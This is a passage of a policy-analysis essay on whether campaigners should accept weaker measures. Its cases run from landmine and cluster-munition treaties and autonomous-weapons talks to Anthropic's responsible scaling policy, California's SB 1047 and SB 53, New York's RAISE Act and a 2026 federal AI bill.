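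In May 1996 the members agreed on a revised protocol instead. It required antipersonnel mines to be detectable. Mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup so that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Countries could put off the main technical requirements for up to nine years.

Campaigners rejected the protocol as far too weak. They argued that it would encourage rich countries to buy more advanced mines, and that poor countries would see no reason to give up cheap ones while rich armies kept theirs. The protocol still passed and took effect in 1998, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it. The campaign's refusal therefore did no harm in this respect, because governments adopted the weaker measure anyway.

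The campaign helped build an alternative. Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and a series of meetings led to final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997.

This separate process took away the power that the most reluctant country had in the CCW to hold everyone to its own position. Only countries that broadly accepted a ban could take a full part, and in Oslo they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so a reluctant country had to accept the majority's text or leave. The new treaty also needed only 40 ratifications to take effect, from any countries, so no single country could block it later as India had blocked the test ban.

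### The American exceptions

The United States joined the talks late and asked for several changes. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to exempt some antipersonnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted countries to be able to delay some obligations for nine years and to withdraw if they were attacked.

These requests divided the governments in Oslo. An American signature would have brought in the world's strongest army and might have put pressure on others. Some governments, including Canada's, looked for a way to keep the Americans in. Campaigners insisted on a treaty with no exceptions, because a special rule for Korea would encourage every other country with a dangerous border to ask for one. The Americans couldn't get enough support and withdrew their proposals on 17 September. The other governments adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 countries signed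 it in Ottawa that December.

Campaigners probably lost less than it seemed when the United States stayed out of the mine ban treaty. The country had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and had last used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Even if President Clinton had signed a treaty with exceptions, two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the full nuclear test ban he had signed. The exceptions would have weakened the treaty for everyone, and the United States might still not have joined.

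### What the ban changed

More than 160 countries eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that make mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. Legal trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013.

The treaty wasn't the only reason casualties fell. Several wars ended in those years, and some countries had stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed. But Angola and Cambodia, two of the world's most heavily mined countries, joined the ban, so its members weren't just countries with no use for mines. The stigma also affected some countries outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but in 2014 President Obama largely limited its use of the mines to Korea.

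That influence on outsiders was easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban. By then Russia, which had never joined, had laid huge numbers of mines there. Recorded casualties worldwide rose above 6,000 in 2024, many of them in countries where government forces or armed groups were still laying mines.

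In 2025 five members gave notice that they were leaving. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they couldn't give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for doing so.

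The withdrawals show that a strict treaty can lose members when their dangerous neighbours stay out. The protocol that campaigners rejected in 1996 now serves as a fallback. All five countries belong to it, and it still requires them to make their mines detectable and to fence their minefields or limit how long they last. If campaigners had blocked the protocol, these countries would now be falling back on much weaker rules.

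The withdrawals don't prove that the American exceptions would have helped. A treaty that let countries withdraw during an attack, as the Americans wanted, would have been even easier for these five to leave. A regional exception like the one for Korea might have kept them in the treaty, but each could then have laid mines along its most dangerous border while remaining a member.

### Blocking the cluster munitions protocol

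A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. When CCW members couldn't agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway started a separate process, like the one on landmines, that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In December 2008, 94 countries signed it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

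These countries then supported a weaker protocol in the CCW. The draft of November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Countries could have kept newer ones that met a technical standard, such as a bomblet failure rate of no more than 1%, and used the rest for up to twelve more years.

The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, and the Red Cross urged governments to reject the draft. On the last day, Costa Rica read out a statement for about fifty countries calling it unacceptable, and the talks collapsed. Any one CCW member could block a text, so these countries' opposition was decisive. Campaigners had only refused to endorse the landmine protocol, but this time they helped to defeat a measure that would otherwise have had a good chance of passing.

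Supporters of the draft protocol had a serious case, because countries outside the ban held at least 85% of the world's cluster munitions, by American estimates. The United States said the protocol would immediately have barred it from using over 2 million of its own, which contained more than 100 million bomblets. For comparison, members of the ban had destroyed about 179 million bomblets by the end of 2023. Critics replied that munitions made before 1980 were so old that armies would soon have discarded them anyway.

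### Would a weaker rule have made the weapon legitimate?

Opponents feared that a protocol would state in international law, for the first time, that modern cluster munitions were acceptable, three years after other countries had agreed to ban them all. They also feared that governments that hadn't yet joined the ban could join the protocol instead and say they had dealt with the problem. The Red Cross objected that governments had never before adopted a treaty on the laws of war that protected civilians less than an existing one.

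Invented numbers can show how much depends on this fear. Suppose the ban's members would otherwise cause 30% of the harm from cluster munitions but stop completely, and the protocol would cut the harm everyone else causes by a fifth. The ban alone removes 30% of the harm, and the two together remove 44%. Blocking the protocol is therefore a mistake unless the protocol would do damage of its own. If the stigma from the ban cuts the outsiders' harm by more than a fifth, and the protocol would destroy that stigma, blocking it is right.

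Some evidence suggests a stigma against cluster munitions, though it seems to have been weakest where armies thought the weapons mattered most. In 2016 the United States suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying it with more in 2023.

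The protocol might not have prevented this either. If it had taken effect in 2013, the twelve-year transition would have lasted until 2025, so both sides could have kept using munitions made since 1980. The protocol would have made more difference to American policy. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less, but it dropped the promise in 2017. The United States would have found it much harder to abandon a ratified protocol.

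Campaigners therefore seem to have lost more by refusing in 2011 than in 1996. They already had their strong treaty, and its members were unlikely to leave because of a weaker protocol. Campaigners gave up some restraint on the largest producers to protect a stigma of uncertain strength. The case for blocking the protocol depends mainly on how many countries might otherwise have chosen it over the ban, and there is no good way to count them.

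### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. After the CCW's 2021 review conference failed to start treaty negotiations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to block the majority. In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

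The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, rejects non-binding rules as a substitute for law. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected from the meeting weren't enough. In its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign called anything less than negotiations on a binding treaty unacceptable that year. It also asked governments not to let anyone weaken the experts' text.

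Although the campaign refused to compromise on whether talks should lead to law, it was more flexible about the text. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked, but it still urged governments to use the draft as a basis for negotiations and add the ban later.

Support for this approach had grown. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. About 130 countries favour a binding treaty in some form. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. But ThePrint reported in March that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat chairing the expert talks, already expected governments to miss that deadline.

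### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, led by Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the whole week's work had to take place informally. Earlier meetings had also seen procedural disputes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) noted that governments had struggled to find anyone willing to chair the conference, and called this unsurprising given those disputes.

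*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account includes the successive drafts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the main terms were in dispute, including whether to say "negotiate" or "consider and formulate". On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

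The majority then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still committed governments to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both the commitment to negotiate and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, without saying whether it would be binding.

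ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could look disappointing. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The treaty's supporters could have blocked the text, as fifty countries blocked one in 2011, but they accepted it. If they had blocked it, the experts' mandate would have ended with no replacement, giving supporters a strong reason to start a separate process at once. Accepting it kept Russia and the United States in the talks, though either can still veto any outcome. The agreement contains no rule that could legitimise the weapons. Its main drawback is a delay of up to two years while armies buy and use more of them.

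The delay can also postpone a move to another forum. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that supporters are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. But he thought a separate process like the one in Oslo would depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce. Governments that dislike confrontation now have a reason to wait for the results.

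### Going ahead without the military powers

Campaigners can avoid the consensus rule at the start of negotiations without leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any member can propose a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The conference goes ahead if a majority of members, at least 65, agrees. By August 2026, 66 members, one more than needed, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. But some of them may hesitate to support a conference that the United States or Russia opposes.

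Governments could also negotiate through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or hold their own conference as they did in Oslo. In 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But voting for a resolution is much easier than giving up a weapon, and many of those 166 governments might not join a strict treaty.

Landmines were a favourable case for going ahead without the military powers. They were an old technology, their victims were easy to photograph, and many officers had come to doubt they were worth using. Autonomous weapons are new, and armies fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere increasingly think they need them. Countries near Russia have already left the landmine ban because Russia stayed out of it, and they would probably be even more reluctant to give up a weapon they expect to decide future wars.

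The nuclear ban treaty shows how little a separate treaty can achieve when the countries that have the weapons don't join. Countries without nuclear weapons negotiated it in 2017, with 122 voting in favour. It has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined and none has destroyed a warhead because of it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could do more than that, because many more countries could build or buy them, and a ban could stop some before they do. It might also restrict exports and make it awkward for countries outside the treaty to use the weapons alongside allies who had joined. Some of those countries might join later, as France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. Until then, the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would be free to use them.

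## AI safety: company policies and state laws

Frontier AI companies wrote their own first detailed safety rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Outside groups couldn't amend the policy or vote it down, but AI safety advocates still had to decide whether to endorse it. Many of the arguments they made came up again when California and New York began to write AI safety laws.

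### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

Much of the idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a company states which abilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards and when it would have to stop. Suppose tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company wouldn't release the model if it couldn't keep users from getting that help, and it wouldn't build more models like it until it could keep thieves from copying them.

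METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if the tests found something dangerous.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, attacked the policies that October. They thought all work towards artificial general intelligence should already have stopped, and that continuing carried more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. They wrote that many advocates privately agreed with them but publicly backed whatever seemed feasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every statement was true, because it predictably misled people about what the advocates believed.

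Leahy and Alfour also thought that endorsing scaling policies was bad strategy. When well-known safety researchers praised the policies, outsiders concluded that there was an acceptable way to continue, and told Leahy and Alfour that they spoke for a minority. According to them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This is an example of the compromise effect reducing support for a moratorium.

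One reader replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. This defends advocates who say publicly that they want $20, but not those who let people think $15 is enough. Another reader doubted that most people at the companies and funders wanted a halt, and worried that critics would start treating real disagreement as secret dishonesty.

Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, who had done much of the thinking behind METR's proposal, for his silence. But that same month Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately". He also thought a very good policy could cut the risk tenfold, and accepted that a company still imposing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible.

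Christiano endorsed the policies mainly because he expected them to make regulation more likely. He thought they would give regulators existing practices to copy and experience with tests, and make serious precautions seem normal. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. In the same essay, he also asked for a stronger measure than the policies.

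Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy made a similar case in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree to pause under certain conditions, and that this consensus would lead to well-enforced regulation. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. This makes his endorsement weaker evidence that the policies are good, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

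The criticism had one visible effect, which was that METR edited its page on 26 October after readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. In the new text, METR said it did not intend the policies to replace regulation "now or in the future". The critics had risked very little, since no vote depended on their support.

### What became of the promises

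Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy when it published the third version that February, and credited it with pushing its own staff to build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had done so by early 2026.

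A reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay suspected that Anthropic, which Amazon had just promised $4 billion, would avoid declaring that a model needed the next level of protection. In May 2025, Anthropic applied that level to a model as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the safeguards were necessary.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but this didn't happen. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Meanwhile, Anthropic found that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition and growth.

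The new version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security against theft by foreign states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Its main reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had always contained an escape clause, first for extreme emergencies and later for when a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without similar safeguards.

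They disliked the change at first, then came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that if one company can't act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as its record of changes shows.

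The participants in the 2023 quarrel resumed it in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's online post explaining the rewrite he had led. One early defender said that the case for the policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. Another person told a leading critic that the critic's view had held up better. Karnofsky replied that the demand to pause now had held up even worse, since he had seen almost no political appetite for it. The critic had never expected much, and had wanted an early pause mainly because it would make later ones easier.

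The critic also estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into testing models and designing conditional promises. Others thought that figure too high. If it is even roughly right, backing the weaker measure did the most harm by taking up years of work that people might have spent on the stronger one. A group can sign a letter of support for the weaker measure without diverting much work from the stronger one.

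The critics correctly expected a company to abandon a costly promise once its rivals didn't match it. The defenders correctly expected the policies to shape regulation, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks. But neither California nor New York wrote the promise to pause into law. Nobody can say whether governments would have considered a halt if prominent researchers had refused to endorse anything less.

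On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei set out principles for legislation and said Anthropic had voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, responded the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The group's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The group gave Amodei credit but made clear that it was not satisfied, which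 is roughly what Leahy and Alfour had asked of the advocates they criticised in 2023.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI. In August, legislators removed a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. These changes brought the bill closer to what Anthropic had requested but didn't win over OpenAI, Meta or Google. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

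In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which demands less and places most of its duties on the largest developers. A campaigner who took the veto message to mean that he wanted a stronger bill would have misjudged what he would sign.

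| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Yes | No, but companies must follow their own plans |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
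| Largest penalty | 30% of the cost of the computing used to train the model | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the largest penalty under SB 1047 would have been $30 million, thirty times the maximum under SB 53. SB 1047's duty of care mattered more than the larger penalty, because a company with an inadequate plan could have broken the law even if it followed the plan exactly. A company that follows a weak plan has mostly complied with SB 53.

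Between the two bills, the expert group Newsom had convened published draft recommendations that divided safety advocates, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025). Some groups backed the draft, which included outside audits, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher rules to hold companies to account. Wiener planned to base SB 53 on the experts' work, but audits were dropped from the bill in its last weeks, so the groups that had accepted the draft as a reasonable compromise didn't get everything in it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

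The weaker bill, SB 53, attracted new supporters. Anthropic moved from conditional support for SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, praised the restraint of SB 53's drafters. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's rules by following federal or European ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wanted further changes until the end.

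Something similar happened that year with another California bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's plan for voluntary AI testing. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* named Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an early critic of SB 1047, among the plan's supporters. Unsurprisingly, people who thought one bill too strict preferred a milder one. Newsom's change of position decided the outcome, because his veto alone had killed SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped reassure him, and his own experts' report gave him another reason to sign.

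### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to Salib, its two main duties would require companies that spent at least $100 million on training to publish safety plans for their most powerful models and to take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

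Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53 and removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York still went further than California in some respects, setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office to oversee developers.

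This is the clearest sign so far that a weaker measure can limit a stronger one. Hochul could point to an existing law in the industry's home state, and companies could ask New York to match it. Without SB 53, she might have signed a stricter act or vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Salib had predicted part of this. Opponents of the RAISE Act feared a patchwork of conflicting state laws, and he replied that a first law can't conflict with anything and that later states could simply copy it. New York did copy much of California's SB 53, including its omissions. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315. If a third state requires the audits or the duty of care that California gave up, SB 53 will look more like a minimum for other states than a limit on what they require.

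### Taking the law on offer

Salib defended accepting such laws by comparing them with what critics could realistically get instead. The critics complained that terms like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague, that state officials had too few resources, and that penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He accepted many of these objections but noted that they apply to almost any law. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act had already dealt with some of them, for example by covering only developers that spent over $100 million on training and by barring private lawsuits.

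Campaigners for stricter rules can also find a loophole or a missing power in any bill. By Salib's test, such a flaw justifies rejecting the bill only if a likely alternative would fix it.

One AI safety writer reached a similar conclusion despite favouring a much stricter policy, an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can prove it safe. The writer thinks weak rules do little to prevent a catastrophe directly, but can expose frightening behaviour early and create some of the monitoring that a ban would need. The writer expected little from published safety plans in particular, because companies already had them and would drop their commitments when these became inconvenient.

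The writer still supports such bills, but distinguishes between endorsing them and working on them. Drafting a weak bill takes time away from working on a strong one, while a public statement takes almost no time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't competing with stronger bills, so supporting them didn't take votes away from anything better. For this reason, many organisations that spend most of their time on strong measures issued statements of support.

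This is the most persuasive argument for a group like the licensing group to sign. It would be weaker if a licensing bill were before the same committee, because legislators could then use support for published plans as a reason to drop licences. Legislators might also still become complacent.

### Did SB 1047 hide the real danger?

In a 2025 online argument, an advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence judged that SB 1047 had done no good and possibly considerable harm, even though it failed. The advocate objected that the bill didn't mention extinction. By asking companies for safety plans and reports, the advocate argued, its supporters had implied that such paperwork could handle the problem and that anyone who spoke of AI killing everyone wasn't serious. The advocate also thought the bill might have turned politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance against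 what they saw as rules for an ordinary young industry.

The advocate had wanted a bill that named the danger, cited the scientists who had warned of it, and contained measures proportionate to it. The advocate conceded that such a bill would probably have been less likely to pass, but thought it would have helped the public debate more.

A critic asked who would have supported SB 1047 only if it had been stricter. The companies and investors who fought the bill would not have supported a stricter one. The critic thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that politicians had become more willing to discuss the danger almost entirely because AI had improved. An advocate replied that this shift had begun earlier than the critic thought, and credited it to people who had spent years bluntly explaining the danger to members of Congress.

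Neither could separate these causes, because AI models improved during the same years that advocates were holding their meetings. The critic had the stronger argument about the bill itself, because supporters who couldn't get Newsom to sign SB 1047 probably couldn't have got him to sign a stricter bill. But the advocate's case depended mostly on the debate after the vote, which nobody has measured.

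Another participant argued that people who think catastrophe is possible but not likely, with a chance of 25%, would be misleading others if they simply demanded that companies stop, because a badly designed halt might make many futures worse. Someone answered that these people often agree that the present race is unacceptable, yet tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The participant accepted this and resolved to say more often that they wished people wouldn't build systems that could cause a catastrophe.

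Supporters of SB 1047 could have talked about extinction in every hearing and still endorsed the bill, though this might have lost the bill some votes.

### Moderates, radicals and respectability

A group deciding whether to endorse a bill has to estimate how much the bill would help and how it would affect later laws. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) that moderates, meaning people who ask AI companies for fairly cheap safety measures, are better placed than radicals to judge such things. Moderates have to persuade well-informed staff who notice weak arguments, and they soon learn whether the company did what they asked. Radicals speak mostly to politicians and the public, who know less about AI and need simpler, more dramatic messages.

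Shlegeris was careful not to claim that moderates therefore have the right strategy, and he admired some of the radicals' projects. He also conceded that moderates can become too friendly with companies. An opponent answered that moderates had been badly wrong about AI, citing a well-known forecast from around 2020 with a median date of 2050 for human-level systems, and thought they had adopted such views because their colleagues found them reasonable. Someone else pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, which is the combination needed in this dispute. A group convinced that only licences are enough can still consult moderates about whether a particular clause would work.

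Shlegeris's advantage also depends on the audience. Company staff can tell an advocate which safeguards are practical, but they are poor judges of whether a legislature would pass a licensing law, and they may not want one.

Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that advocates worry far too much about seeming respectable. He designed a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to approach politicians directly, although experts had warned him that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction or binding rules on superintelligence. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

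Those numbers seem inconsistent with the claim that strong demands always lose campaigners access to politicians. They fit Alfour's explanation that most politicians had never heard the case. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and signing a campaign statement is much less politically risky than voting for a law that companies oppose. The campaign also shows only that an open demand can win support, because ControlAI didn't have to defeat a weaker bill to get those signatures.

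### Washington State's facial recognition law

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025) argued that a weak law can be as harmful as none if it makes companies' existing behaviour look legitimate. The three researchers, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, were responding to Amodei's call for a national transparency standard. They feared a federal law that would require disclosures and stop states from requiring more. They wanted disclosure rules too, but alongside testing before release and bans on the worst uses of AI.

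Brennan and colleagues' main example was facial recognition. By 2019 many campaigners wanted to ban police from using it. Several companies then stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it, but they backed only mild rules. In 2020 Washington State passed a law with support from Microsoft, which employed the bill's sponsor. Brennan and colleagues describe its provisions as optional audits and consultation, far short of a ban.

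That description is somewhat harsh, because the law also required agencies to publish reports on the systems they planned to use, and police generally needed a warrant to track people or identify them in real time. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington still opposed the bill and asked for a moratorium, arguing that weak rules would help legitimise the technology's spread. The bill passed anyway, so campaigners didn't lose its protections by refusing to endorse it.

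Campaigners didn't get the statewide ban they wanted. But in June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition. The state law hadn't barred local governments from going further, so campaigners could still win a strict rule in the state's largest county. The example therefore gives much more support to the fear of laws that bar stricter ones than to the claim that any weak law prevents stricter ones.

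Brennan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential, but that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later. A company's support for regulation in general doesn't reliably predict whether it will support a particular bill. Still, Anthropic supported SB 53, and that law added new duties.

### Who actually refused?

This record contains surprisingly few refusals to endorse a weaker measure. Leahy and Alfour clearly declined to endorse company policies and urged others to do the same. The federal law that Brennan and colleagues opposed was hypothetical. The advocate who regretted SB 1047 criticised how its supporters had written and presented it, which is different from withholding support before a vote. Christiano endorsed company policies while asking for regulation, and many groups that want far stricter rules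 publicly supported SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In California, the formal opposition that mattered came mostly from companies and business groups that wanted less regulation. They won changes in both bills by making their support conditional or threatening to oppose them. Safety groups had a weaker bargaining position because legislators knew that most of these groups preferred even a modest law to none. A few safety groups might have gained something by announcing that they would stay neutral unless SB 53 kept its audits. But they probably couldn't have saved the audits, because the bill's sponsor was trying to satisfy a governor who had vetoed the previous bill.

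### Stepping stones or ceilings?

The move from company policies to state laws looks like policy sequencing. Companies tried out safety frameworks and legislators copied them, turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could add to the case for stricter rules.

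Other evidence suggests that a weaker law can act as a ceiling. SB 53 gave Hochul a milder model for the RAISE Act. It also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which the company did less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and a developer that changes the framework it publishes under SB 53 has to explain the change but doesn't need the state's permission. Requiring companies to keep promises they write themselves also gives them a reason to promise less.

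The laws are too new to show whether accepting a weaker measure helps or hurts the cause. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended act takes effect in January 2027. If a stricter law follows, the rapid progress of AI could be more responsible for it than either of these laws. The most useful evidence would be a state strengthening a weak law because of an incident report made under it or a whistleblower it protected. Congress could override state laws before that happens.

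## AI safety in the US Congress, 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have set federal safety rules and, in exchange, stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, displacing the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preempting state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. Trahan wrote that she supported the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

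### June: federal rules at the states' expense

The draft's safety rules resembled California's but had larger penalties. As Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations. States could still have regulated how people used AI.

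Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said the draft fell short and didn't justify overriding the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. That week ARI had begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. She was a sensible target because Obernolte had struggled to recruit a Democrat.

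Other critics had more direct influence. The House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' commentary *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry and labour groups opposed it too, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors had published the text as a discussion draft to collect objections, so critics could ask for changes without having to defeat a bill.

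### July: the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. Companies that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have had to hire a licensed outside organisation to check continuously whether their precautions were good enough.

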